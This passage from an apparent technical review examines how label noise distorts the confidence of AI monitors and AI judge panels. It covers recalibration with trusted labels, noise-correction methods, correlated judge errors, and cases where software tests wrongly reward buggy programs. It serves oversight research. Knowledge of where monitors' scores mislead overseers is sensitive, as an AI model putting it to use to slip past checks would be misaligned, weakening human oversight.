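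*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested sending an AI fact-checker's least confident judgments to people. The AI judged each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgments that agreed with the most common one. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was at most 62%, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, whereas sending 280 at random would have lowered it to about 86.7%. When people could also see the search results and evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

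The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it was among the best on these same sentences, which had trusted labels, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences. The AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, but routing required only a useful ranking of sentences by confidence and a good cutoff.

### Combining warnings and adding up harm

Combining only the most likely answers from several monitors can give the wrong result. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful, and two monitors examine different evidence about the same output. Each puts the chance of harm at 10%, so both would call the output harmless. If their evidence is independent among harmful outputs and among harmless ones, each monitor's evidence multiplies the odds of harm by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. Together, they multiply the odds by 121, which gives a 55% chance of harm.

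This calculation requires accurate probabilities. If reviewers miss half of the harmful outputs, the base rate appears to be 0.5%, each monitor reports 5%, and the combined estimate falls to 36%. If 10% of labels are instead flipped at random, the combined estimate is 28%.

Estimating total harm also requires probabilities. If each of 10,000 outputs has a 1% chance of being harmful, the most likely answer for every output is "harmless", but about 100 are harmful. Adding up the noisy posteriors gives an estimate of 1,080 harmful outputs if 10% of labels are flipped at random, and 50 if reviewers miss half of the harmful outputs.

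### How miscalibrated are models trained on noisy labels?

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how wrong labels affect a 395-million-parameter model that sorts messages, for example by choosing which department should handle a ticket. They took 2,818 training examples labelled by a language model, replaced some of the labels with wrong ones, trained the model on these examples, and tested it on 1,065 others whose labels they left unchanged. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

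| Wrong labels added | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 7.0% | +6.6 points |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 13.1% | −12.3 points |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 24.4% | −24.3 points |
| 20%, usual confusions | 79.4% | 8.9% | −7.2 points |

Each noisy result comes from a single training run. With 40% random errors, the model's average confidence was about 54%, close to the roughly 50% expected from a model calibrated to the noisy labels. The developers' training program also adjusts the model's confidence on held-back examples, which had wrong labels too. The last row is more worrying for an overseer. When the wrong label was always the option the model tended to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell more than with random errors at the same rate, but the gap between accuracy and the lower confidence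 was smaller.

A strong model trained by a weaker one can be overconfident instead. If the weak model always gives the same answer to the same input, its answers don't show how uncertain it is. A student that copies a 90% accurate teacher perfectly will be almost 100% confident and still wrong 10% of the time. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that language models trained only on the teacher's top answer were overconfident, while those trained on all of the teacher's probabilities had a low expected calibration error.

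The teacher's probabilities help only if they are accurate. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, with two classes, the student's expected calibration error (ECE) differs from the teacher's by at most √(1 − e^(−d)), where d is the average KL divergence between their predictions. The bound is loose, since even with d = 0.01, a student could have an ECE of up to 15% when its teacher's is 5%. In their experiments on choosing harmless responses, the weakest teachers, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Base, had ECEs of 4.9% and 4.2% after training on true labels. Larger students tended to be less well calibrated. Training them for longer on the teacher's predictions reduced their ECE, but also their accuracy.

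Accuracy and calibration can also conflict by design. One method in Burns and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) mixes the weak model's probability with the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, the rounded answer had a weight of up to 75%. At that maximum weight, if the weak model gives an answer a 60% chance and the student also favors that answer, the training target becomes 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 = 90%. This can help the student overrule the weak model's mistakes, but the target no longer measures how likely the answer is to be right.

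### Does an overseer need trustworthy confidence?

One view is that a reliable most likely answer already extends supervision. A student can be right where its labellers often err, and a model can improve when trained against a verifier that is wrong much of the time. This view is strongest when the input determines the true answer. If a full transcript shows whether an output was harmful, the true probability of harm, h, is either 0 or 1, and with 10% random flips the noisy posterior is either 10% or 90%. Blocking above 50% is then right whether releasing a harmful output is 20 or 20,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The monitor in the earlier example blocked everything only because it treated labelling errors as uncertainty about the output.

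The opposing position is that real students make mistakes, and an overseer without trustworthy confidence cannot tell where to look for them. Suppose 5% of a monitor's "harmless" verdicts are wrong. That is above the 4.8% cutoff, so an overseer who knows only the average should block all of those outputs. Now suppose a confidence score separates the 90% of verdicts with a 1% error rate from the 10% with a 41% error rate. The overseer can release the first group and block the second:

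| Policy for 1,000 "harmless" verdicts | Harmful outputs released | Harmless outputs blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Block all | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Release the 900 safer ones | 9 | 59 | 239 |

Defenders of the first position can reply that the overseer needs only a rough score to sort the verdicts into groups and a few trusted labels to measure each group's error rate. The score need not be calibrated or come from the noisy labels. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), for example, the software tests accepted some wrong programs, yet training against them did no measurable harm to average performance on new tasks. Close to half of the reward that the tests gave wrongly still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify without running any training. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets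 of tests removed about half of the wrongful acceptances.

A counterargument is that sorting works only if the doubtful cases can be recognized as doubtful. Instance-only noise can reverse the order of two cases, and a student that has copied its teacher's mistakes may be most confident about those mistakes. *Trust Functions* scores each weak label using features of the input and the weak model's prediction. Such scores can direct an overseer to the teacher's mistakes only if those features differ between the teacher's right and wrong answers.

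## How can calibrated confidence be recovered with some trusted labels?

An overseer who doubts a monitor's confidence can collect trusted labels, measure how often the monitor is right at each score, and adjust the scores to match. This can calibrate the scores without recovering the clean posterior. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.7, the noisy posterior, to two equally common groups of inputs. In the first group, the clean posterior is 0.9 and labellers flip 25% of the labels. In the second, the clean posterior is 0.7 and labellers flip none. Among the trusted labels for these inputs, 80% are 1s, so recalibration raises the score to 0.8 for both groups. The new score is calibrated, but it is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

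This is good enough for some purposes, such as estimating how many true labels are 1s. A thousand inputs drawn equally from the two groups contain about 800 true 1s, as the score predicts. But an overseer who accepts answers only above 85% should accept the first group, and a score of 0.8 leads them to reject it. An overseer with a cutoff of 75% should reject the second group, and the same score leads them to accept it. The calibration also depends on the mix of inputs. If the first group grows to 90% of the total, 88% of the true labels are 1s, and the score is no longer calibrated.

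*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) measures this problem by splitting a score's average error into three parts. The calibration loss comes from scores that are too high or too low on average, the grouping loss from inputs that share a score but have different clean posteriors, and the irreducible loss from true labels that the input does not fully determine. With squared error, the noisy score of 0.7 has losses of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.15 respectively, and recalibration removes only the calibration loss.

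Trusted labels can reveal some of the grouping loss if the overseer splits inputs with the same score by a visible feature. In the example, a hundred trusted labels from each group would contain about 90 true 1s for one group and 70 for the other, a clear difference. This method misses any variation within the subgroups, so it gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

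The main ways to recover confidence differ in what they need and in which of the two goals they reach:

| Method | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Invert the noise formula | The flip rates | The clean posterior, or its average over a group |
| Recalibrate the score | Trusted labels across the range of scores | A calibrated score, which equals the clean posterior if the noise preserves the ranking |
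| Estimate a flip rate for each input | Evidence that links flip rates to features | The clean posterior, if the estimates are right |
| Use stated confidence or repeated labels | Labellers with calibrated confidence, or independent errors | The clean posterior |

### Inverting the noise formula

When both true labels have the same flip rate, the noise formula gives

η(x) = (η̃(x) − ρ(x)) / (1 − 2ρ(x)).

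The division magnifies any error in η̃ by 1/(1 − 2ρ). An error of 2 percentage points becomes 3.3 points at a flip rate of 20% and 10 points at 40%. Errors in the estimated flip rate grow too. If η̃ is 0.58 and the flip rate is 40%, the clean posterior is 0.90, but an overseer who estimated the flip rate at 38% would calculate 0.83, and one who estimated it at 42% would calculate 1.

Trusted labels can be used to estimate the flip rate if it is the same everywhere. If a labeller makes 20 errors on 100 trusted cases, the flip rate is probably between 12% and 28%. A noisy posterior of 0.7 then corresponds to a clean posterior between 0.76 and 0.95.

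An overseer who wants only calibration can invert averages instead of individual posteriors. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and corrects the accuracy of each bin. With K classes and a total error rate ε spread evenly over the wrong labels, a bin with true accuracy A appears to have accuracy

Ã = (1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A)/(K − 1).

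With seven classes and 20% of labels wrong, a bin that is 90% accurate therefore appears 72% accurate. The usual recalibration method would reduce the model's confidence as if it were overconfident. Penso first solves the equation for A, then adjusts the confidence to match. Noise-aware prediction sets use a similar inversion.

Penso tested this on three medical image datasets with three networks each, with a known noise rate of 20%. Ordinary recalibration on the noisy labels left calibration errors of 12% to 19%, and the corrected version left 1.5% to 3.7%. For one network that classified skin lesions, ordinary recalibration increased the error from 3.5% to 18.8%, whereas the corrected version reduced it from 3.5% to 3.0%.

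The correction can fail when the noise rates are estimated. Penso estimated them from noisy labels during training on a chest X-ray dataset where more than 60% of the images belonged to one class. With 5% of labels wrong, the calibration error was 12.8% for the correction with estimated rates, 5.9% for ordinary recalibration, and 4.3% for the correction with the true rates.

### How much a correction rests on

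When used to estimate the overall share of 1s, the same inversion is usually called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points were similar. On 164 pairs with trusted labels, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones.

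If GPT-5.4 called 10% of all pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%. That figure depends heavily on the three false alarms among the 94 dissimilar pairs. One false alarm would have given 10.4%, and six would have given 4.5%. When positives are rare, even a low false alarm rate accounts for many of the positive verdicts. The paper's intervals include this sampling error, but its correction also requires the judge's error rates to be the same across all 65,704 pairs.

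*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge's two flip rates sum to nearly 1. It also notes that developers can reuse the judge's measured error rates to evaluate a new AI model only if the judge errs at the same rates on that model's answers.

Trusted labels alone sometimes give a more precise estimate than judge verdicts corrected with those labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares the variances of the two estimates. Suppose half of the answers are correct and the judge is equally likely to mislabel correct and incorrect answers. Even with unlimited verdicts, the corrected estimate is more precise only if the judge errs less than about 15% of the time. If 90% of the answers are correct, the limit is about 7%.

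Other estimators combine the two sources more efficiently, but a weak judge still adds little. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges' scores for work tasks with workers' own ratings. The judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in those ratings, so the best linear combination could reduce the standard error by only about 4%.

### Why training can fail even with the true flip rates

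Developers can also build the flip rates into training, and *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) proposes two ways to do it. Backward correction combines the losses for both labels so that their average over the noise equals the clean loss. At a flip rate ρ of 40%, the recorded label gets a weight of 3 and the other label a weight of −2. Negative weights make training unstable. Forward correction converts the model's probability p into the noisy probability (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ and compares that with the recorded label.

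With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model trained with forward correction learns the clean posterior. Feng and colleagues trained a network this way using the true flip rates, to test whether poor estimates of those rates explain the method's disappointing results, as researchers have usually assumed. The network's accuracy still peaked early in training and then fell to the level of a network trained without any correction.

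Forward correction can leave a large network overconfident because the network can fit each training label separately. Suppose an input's only recorded label is 1 and the flip rate is 20%. If the network gives probability p that the true label is 1, forward correction gives the recorded label a probability of 0.6p + 0.2, which is highest when p = 1. The network therefore fits the label best by being certain of it, although one label in five is wrong. The correction works only if the network has to give similar inputs similar answers, so that their labels average out. Once the network has memorised every label, its confidence is 100% everywhere and its calibration error equals its error rate.

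Inputs that rarely appear in the training data have this problem even if the network treats repeated inputs alike. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves that loss correction helps on frequently seen inputs but has a substantial chance of failing on rare ones. If the true label is certain and the flip rate is 30%, an input seen three times has a 22% chance that most of its recorded labels are wrong, while an input seen 25 times has about a 2% chance.

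Feng and colleagues therefore limited what the network could memorise by freezing features it had learned without labels, training only a linear classifier on top, and blending pairs of training examples. At a nominal noise rate of 80%, this raised the accuracy of forward correction from 63.3% to 85.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.9% to 52.7% on CIFAR-100. On the clothing photographs of Clothing1M, however, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 61.9%, probably because the frozen features suited those images less well. Giving the network up to ten labels per CIFAR-10 image also helped. With the true flip rates, accuracy approached that of a method trained only on correctly labelled examples, and the calibration error was much lower.

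### Recalibrating a score with trusted labels

Recalibration does not need the flip rates at all. It takes a trained model's score and learns from trusted labels what probability each score stands for. There are three common methods:

- **Binning** groups inputs with similar scores and replaces each score with the share of true 1s in its group.
- **Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, one for its steepness and one for its position.
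- **Isotonic regression** fits the best increasing function, using the same averaging step as the Isotron.

If the noise preserves the ranking, so that η̃ is a strictly increasing function of η, recalibration recovers the clean posterior. All inputs with the same noisy posterior then have the same clean posterior, so their average is correct for each of them. For the labeller who errs most on unclear cases, every input with a noisy posterior of 0.65 has a clean posterior of 0.75, and about 75% of the trusted labels there will be 1s. For the labeller who errs most on clear cases, a noisy posterior of 0.55 can mean a clean posterior of either 1 or about 0.56. If the two are equally common, recalibration assigns 0.78 to both.

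*Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) describes the true posterior as a score that is both calibrated and sufficient, where "sufficient" means that the score keeps all the information in the features about the true label. Recalibrating a score makes it calibrated but cannot restore information it has already lost.

Binning makes the cost in labels easy to see. If 80% of the inputs in a bin are true 1s, the standard error from n trusted labels is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), and the 95% margin is about twice that:

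| Trusted labels in the bin | Margin of error | Labels for ten such bins |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 250 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 1,000 |
| 400 | ±4 points | 4,000 |
| 1,600 | ±2 points | 16,000 |

Platt scaling needs fewer labels than isotonic regression because it has only two parameters, but its curve may have the wrong shape. Under constant noise with a flip rate of 20%, noisy posteriors of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 correspond to clean ones of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A Platt curve that gets the first two right maps 0.8 to 0.92 instead of 1. Isotonic regression allows any increasing shape, but with few labels it gives many different scores the same value.

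*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* shows a related loss of detail. In this 2026 study, three AI judges graded AI models' diagnoses more strictly than panels of medical experts did. The researchers used 330 expert scores to fit a separate isotonic regression for each judge and criterion. Absolute agreement then improved greatly, but because the judges' scores rose and could not exceed 5, they also moved closer together, which made good and very good diagnoses harder to tell apart.

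Recalibration can even succeed with a score that carries almost no information. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, isotonic regression reduced the average bias of nearly all the AI judges to at most 0.003, but a constant that ignored the judges did about as well. The calibrated scores also gave poor estimates of the share of ratings above a cutoff, with a median error of 10.7 percentage points. If half of the workers rate a task 1 and half rate it 5, a score of 3 is right on average but falls below a cutoff of 4, even though half of the ratings exceed that cutoff. Directly calibrating the probability of passing the cutoff reduced the overall error to at most 0.1 points.

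### Estimating a flip rate for each input

An overseer needs to know how flip rates vary to recover the clean posterior when noise changes the ranking. In *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026) assume that the noise depends only on the instance, which leaves one number to estimate per input instead of a matrix. They offer several efficient ways to estimate it and report good generalisation on images, audio and tabular data, using neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees.

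However, good accuracy does not show that the estimated flip rates are right. For any assumed rate r(x) below 1/2, the corrected posterior (η̃ − r)/(1 − 2r) is on the same side of 1/2 as η̃. An ideal learner therefore makes the same decisions whichever of these rates it assumes, so testing its probabilities requires evidence other than accuracy.

A small audited dataset can be used to recover calibrated confidence. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* estimates the flip rates from cases that have both a trusted and a noisy label, and estimates the noisy posterior η̃ from a much larger noisy dataset. These estimates give a cutoff on η̃. The method relabels only the inputs whose η̃ is safely above or below the cutoff, and either sends the rest to experts or gives them provisional labels that vary during training.

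For the labeller who misses 40% of sick patients and labels 10% of healthy ones sick, the correct cutoff is 0.35. With 100 audited patients of each kind, the estimated cutoff has a safety margin of about 6 percentage points. The group with a noisy posterior of 0.40 is only 5 points above the correct cutoff, so it remains in doubt. Given the flip rates, this group has a 60% chance of being sick, but the method aims to recover only the label "sick".

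*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) models how the most likely clean label, instead of the actual clean label, turns into the noisy one. This is easier because the most likely label is fixed for each input, but it deliberately discards the clean label probabilities. In the paper's example, a class with a clean posterior of 85% and a noisy posterior of 55% gets a target of 100%. A model trained on such targets can be highly accurate, but its confidence does not show where the true answer is uncertain.

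### Asking labellers how sure they are

Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, use a confidence score for each label to approximate the flip rates at each input. Suppose that at input x, labels of 1 are right with probability c1 and labels of 0 with probability c0. Then

η = η̃c1 + (1 − η̃)(1 − c0).

In the first group at the start of this section, c1 is 96% and c0 is 25%, which gives the correct posterior of 0.9. The labellers who wrote 0 would therefore have to report being 25% sure of their answer, but people who were that unsure would have written 1. If they say 60% instead, the estimate falls to about 0.80. Stated confidence helps only if it is calibrated for the label the person gave, and checking that also takes trusted labels.

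Repeated labels avoid this difficulty if the flip rates are equal and the errors independent, because the agreement rate then determines the flip rate. But the estimate needs many pairs of labels. In the same group, two labels agree 62.5% of the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 9.5 points, so the clean posterior could be anywhere from 0.80 to 1. With 10,000 pairs, the range is 0.89 to 0.92.

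More pairs do not help if the labellers share mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of φ, they agree with probability

1 − 2ρ(1 − ρ)(1 − φ).

The extra agreement makes the labellers look more reliable than they are. A correlation of 0.39 would raise the agreement rate in this group from 62.5% to 77%. An overseer who assumed independence would then estimate a flip rate of 13% instead of 25% and a clean posterior of 0.77 instead of 0.90.

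*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. Part of this correlation arose because some items were harder than others, but that also makes a panel's vote less informative. All nine judges were right on 290 of about 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas if their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. The paper estimates that the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes.

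### Calibrating a panel of AI judges

Treating such votes as independent produces extreme overconfidence. Suppose ten judges are each right 75% of the time, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. If the judges' errors were independent, the odds that a unanimous verdict was correct would be 59,049 to 1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that a panel of ten judges carried only 3.51 judges' worth of independent evidence, even when they were unanimous. As a rough calculation, that reduces the odds to about 47 to 1. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

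Trusted labels make the independence assumption unnecessary. The overseer can treat the number of "safe" votes as a score, collect cases with each count, and use trusted labels to measure what fraction are safe. Ten judges give 11 possible counts, so collecting 100 trusted labels for each count would require 1,100 in total. Treating each pattern of votes separately would preserve more information, but the 1,024 possible patterns would require 102,400 labels.

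*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that, on current benchmarks, a single combined score or a vote weighted by each judge's reliability often captured most of the useful signal, although many of the differences were small. Tables of vote patterns were worthwhile in controlled tests where the judges' votes interacted and there were enough labels to fill the cells. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted simple models, including ordinary logistic regression, to between 20 and 320 human-labelled examples. These models consistently improved on the raw judgments in accuracy, calibration and log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

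*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against discarding weak judges. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once we know from trusted labels that its verdicts should be reversed. With perfect calibration, an extra judge can never make the best achievable prediction worse. This argument is sound, but the experiments support it only weakly. Calibrating with 30 trusted labels reduced the log loss on the RewardBench 2 benchmark to 0.006, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 99.4%. Noisy judges are unlikely to justify such certainty. The calibrator could have reached it by learning to predict a fixed code, if the correct answer had the same code in every pair.

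### When only the easy cases have trusted labels

Experts can most easily supply trusted labels for cases they can check. Suppose labellers never reject a sound proof, but miss 10% of the flaws in easy proofs and 60% of the flaws in hard ones. If the noisy posterior is 0.8, an easy proof has a 78% chance of being sound and a hard one has a 50% chance. An overseer who recalibrates on easy proofs will report 78% for both, and checking more easy proofs will make that estimate more precise without correcting the error on hard ones.

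When both classes have the same flip rate, the error is in the opposite direction. If that rate is 5% on easy cases and 35% on hard ones, a noisy posterior of 0.65 corresponds to a clean posterior of 0.67 for an easy case and 1 for a hard one. The first pattern is more worrying, because real judges often miss more flaws than they invent.

Applying a calibration from easy cases to hard ones requires assuming that cases with the same score are equally likely to be true, however difficult they are. Li found that calibration transferred much better from hard cases to easy ones than the reverse, though the same doubt about the labels applies. Giving more weight to the hardest cases in the trusted set helps only if that set contains some cases like the ones in question. The method in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* allows the mix of audited cases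 to differ from the rest, but both must cover the same range of inputs.

Without trusted labels for hard cases, the overseer can only bound the share of sound proofs at a given score. If 80% of the proofs with a score of 0.8 are easy and 78% of those are sound, the share of sound proofs at that score is between 62% and 82%. The easy labels don't narrow the probability that a particular hard proof is sound, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

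A few expert labels for hard cases can be more useful than many labels that are easier to get. Suppose 78% of easy proofs with a given score were found to be sound. If experts check 10 randomly chosen hard proofs with that score and find 5 sound, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%, which still includes 78%. If they check 30 and find 15 sound, the interval runs from 31% to 69%. This excludes 78%, so the overseer has good evidence that the calibration on easy proofs does not carry over to hard ones.
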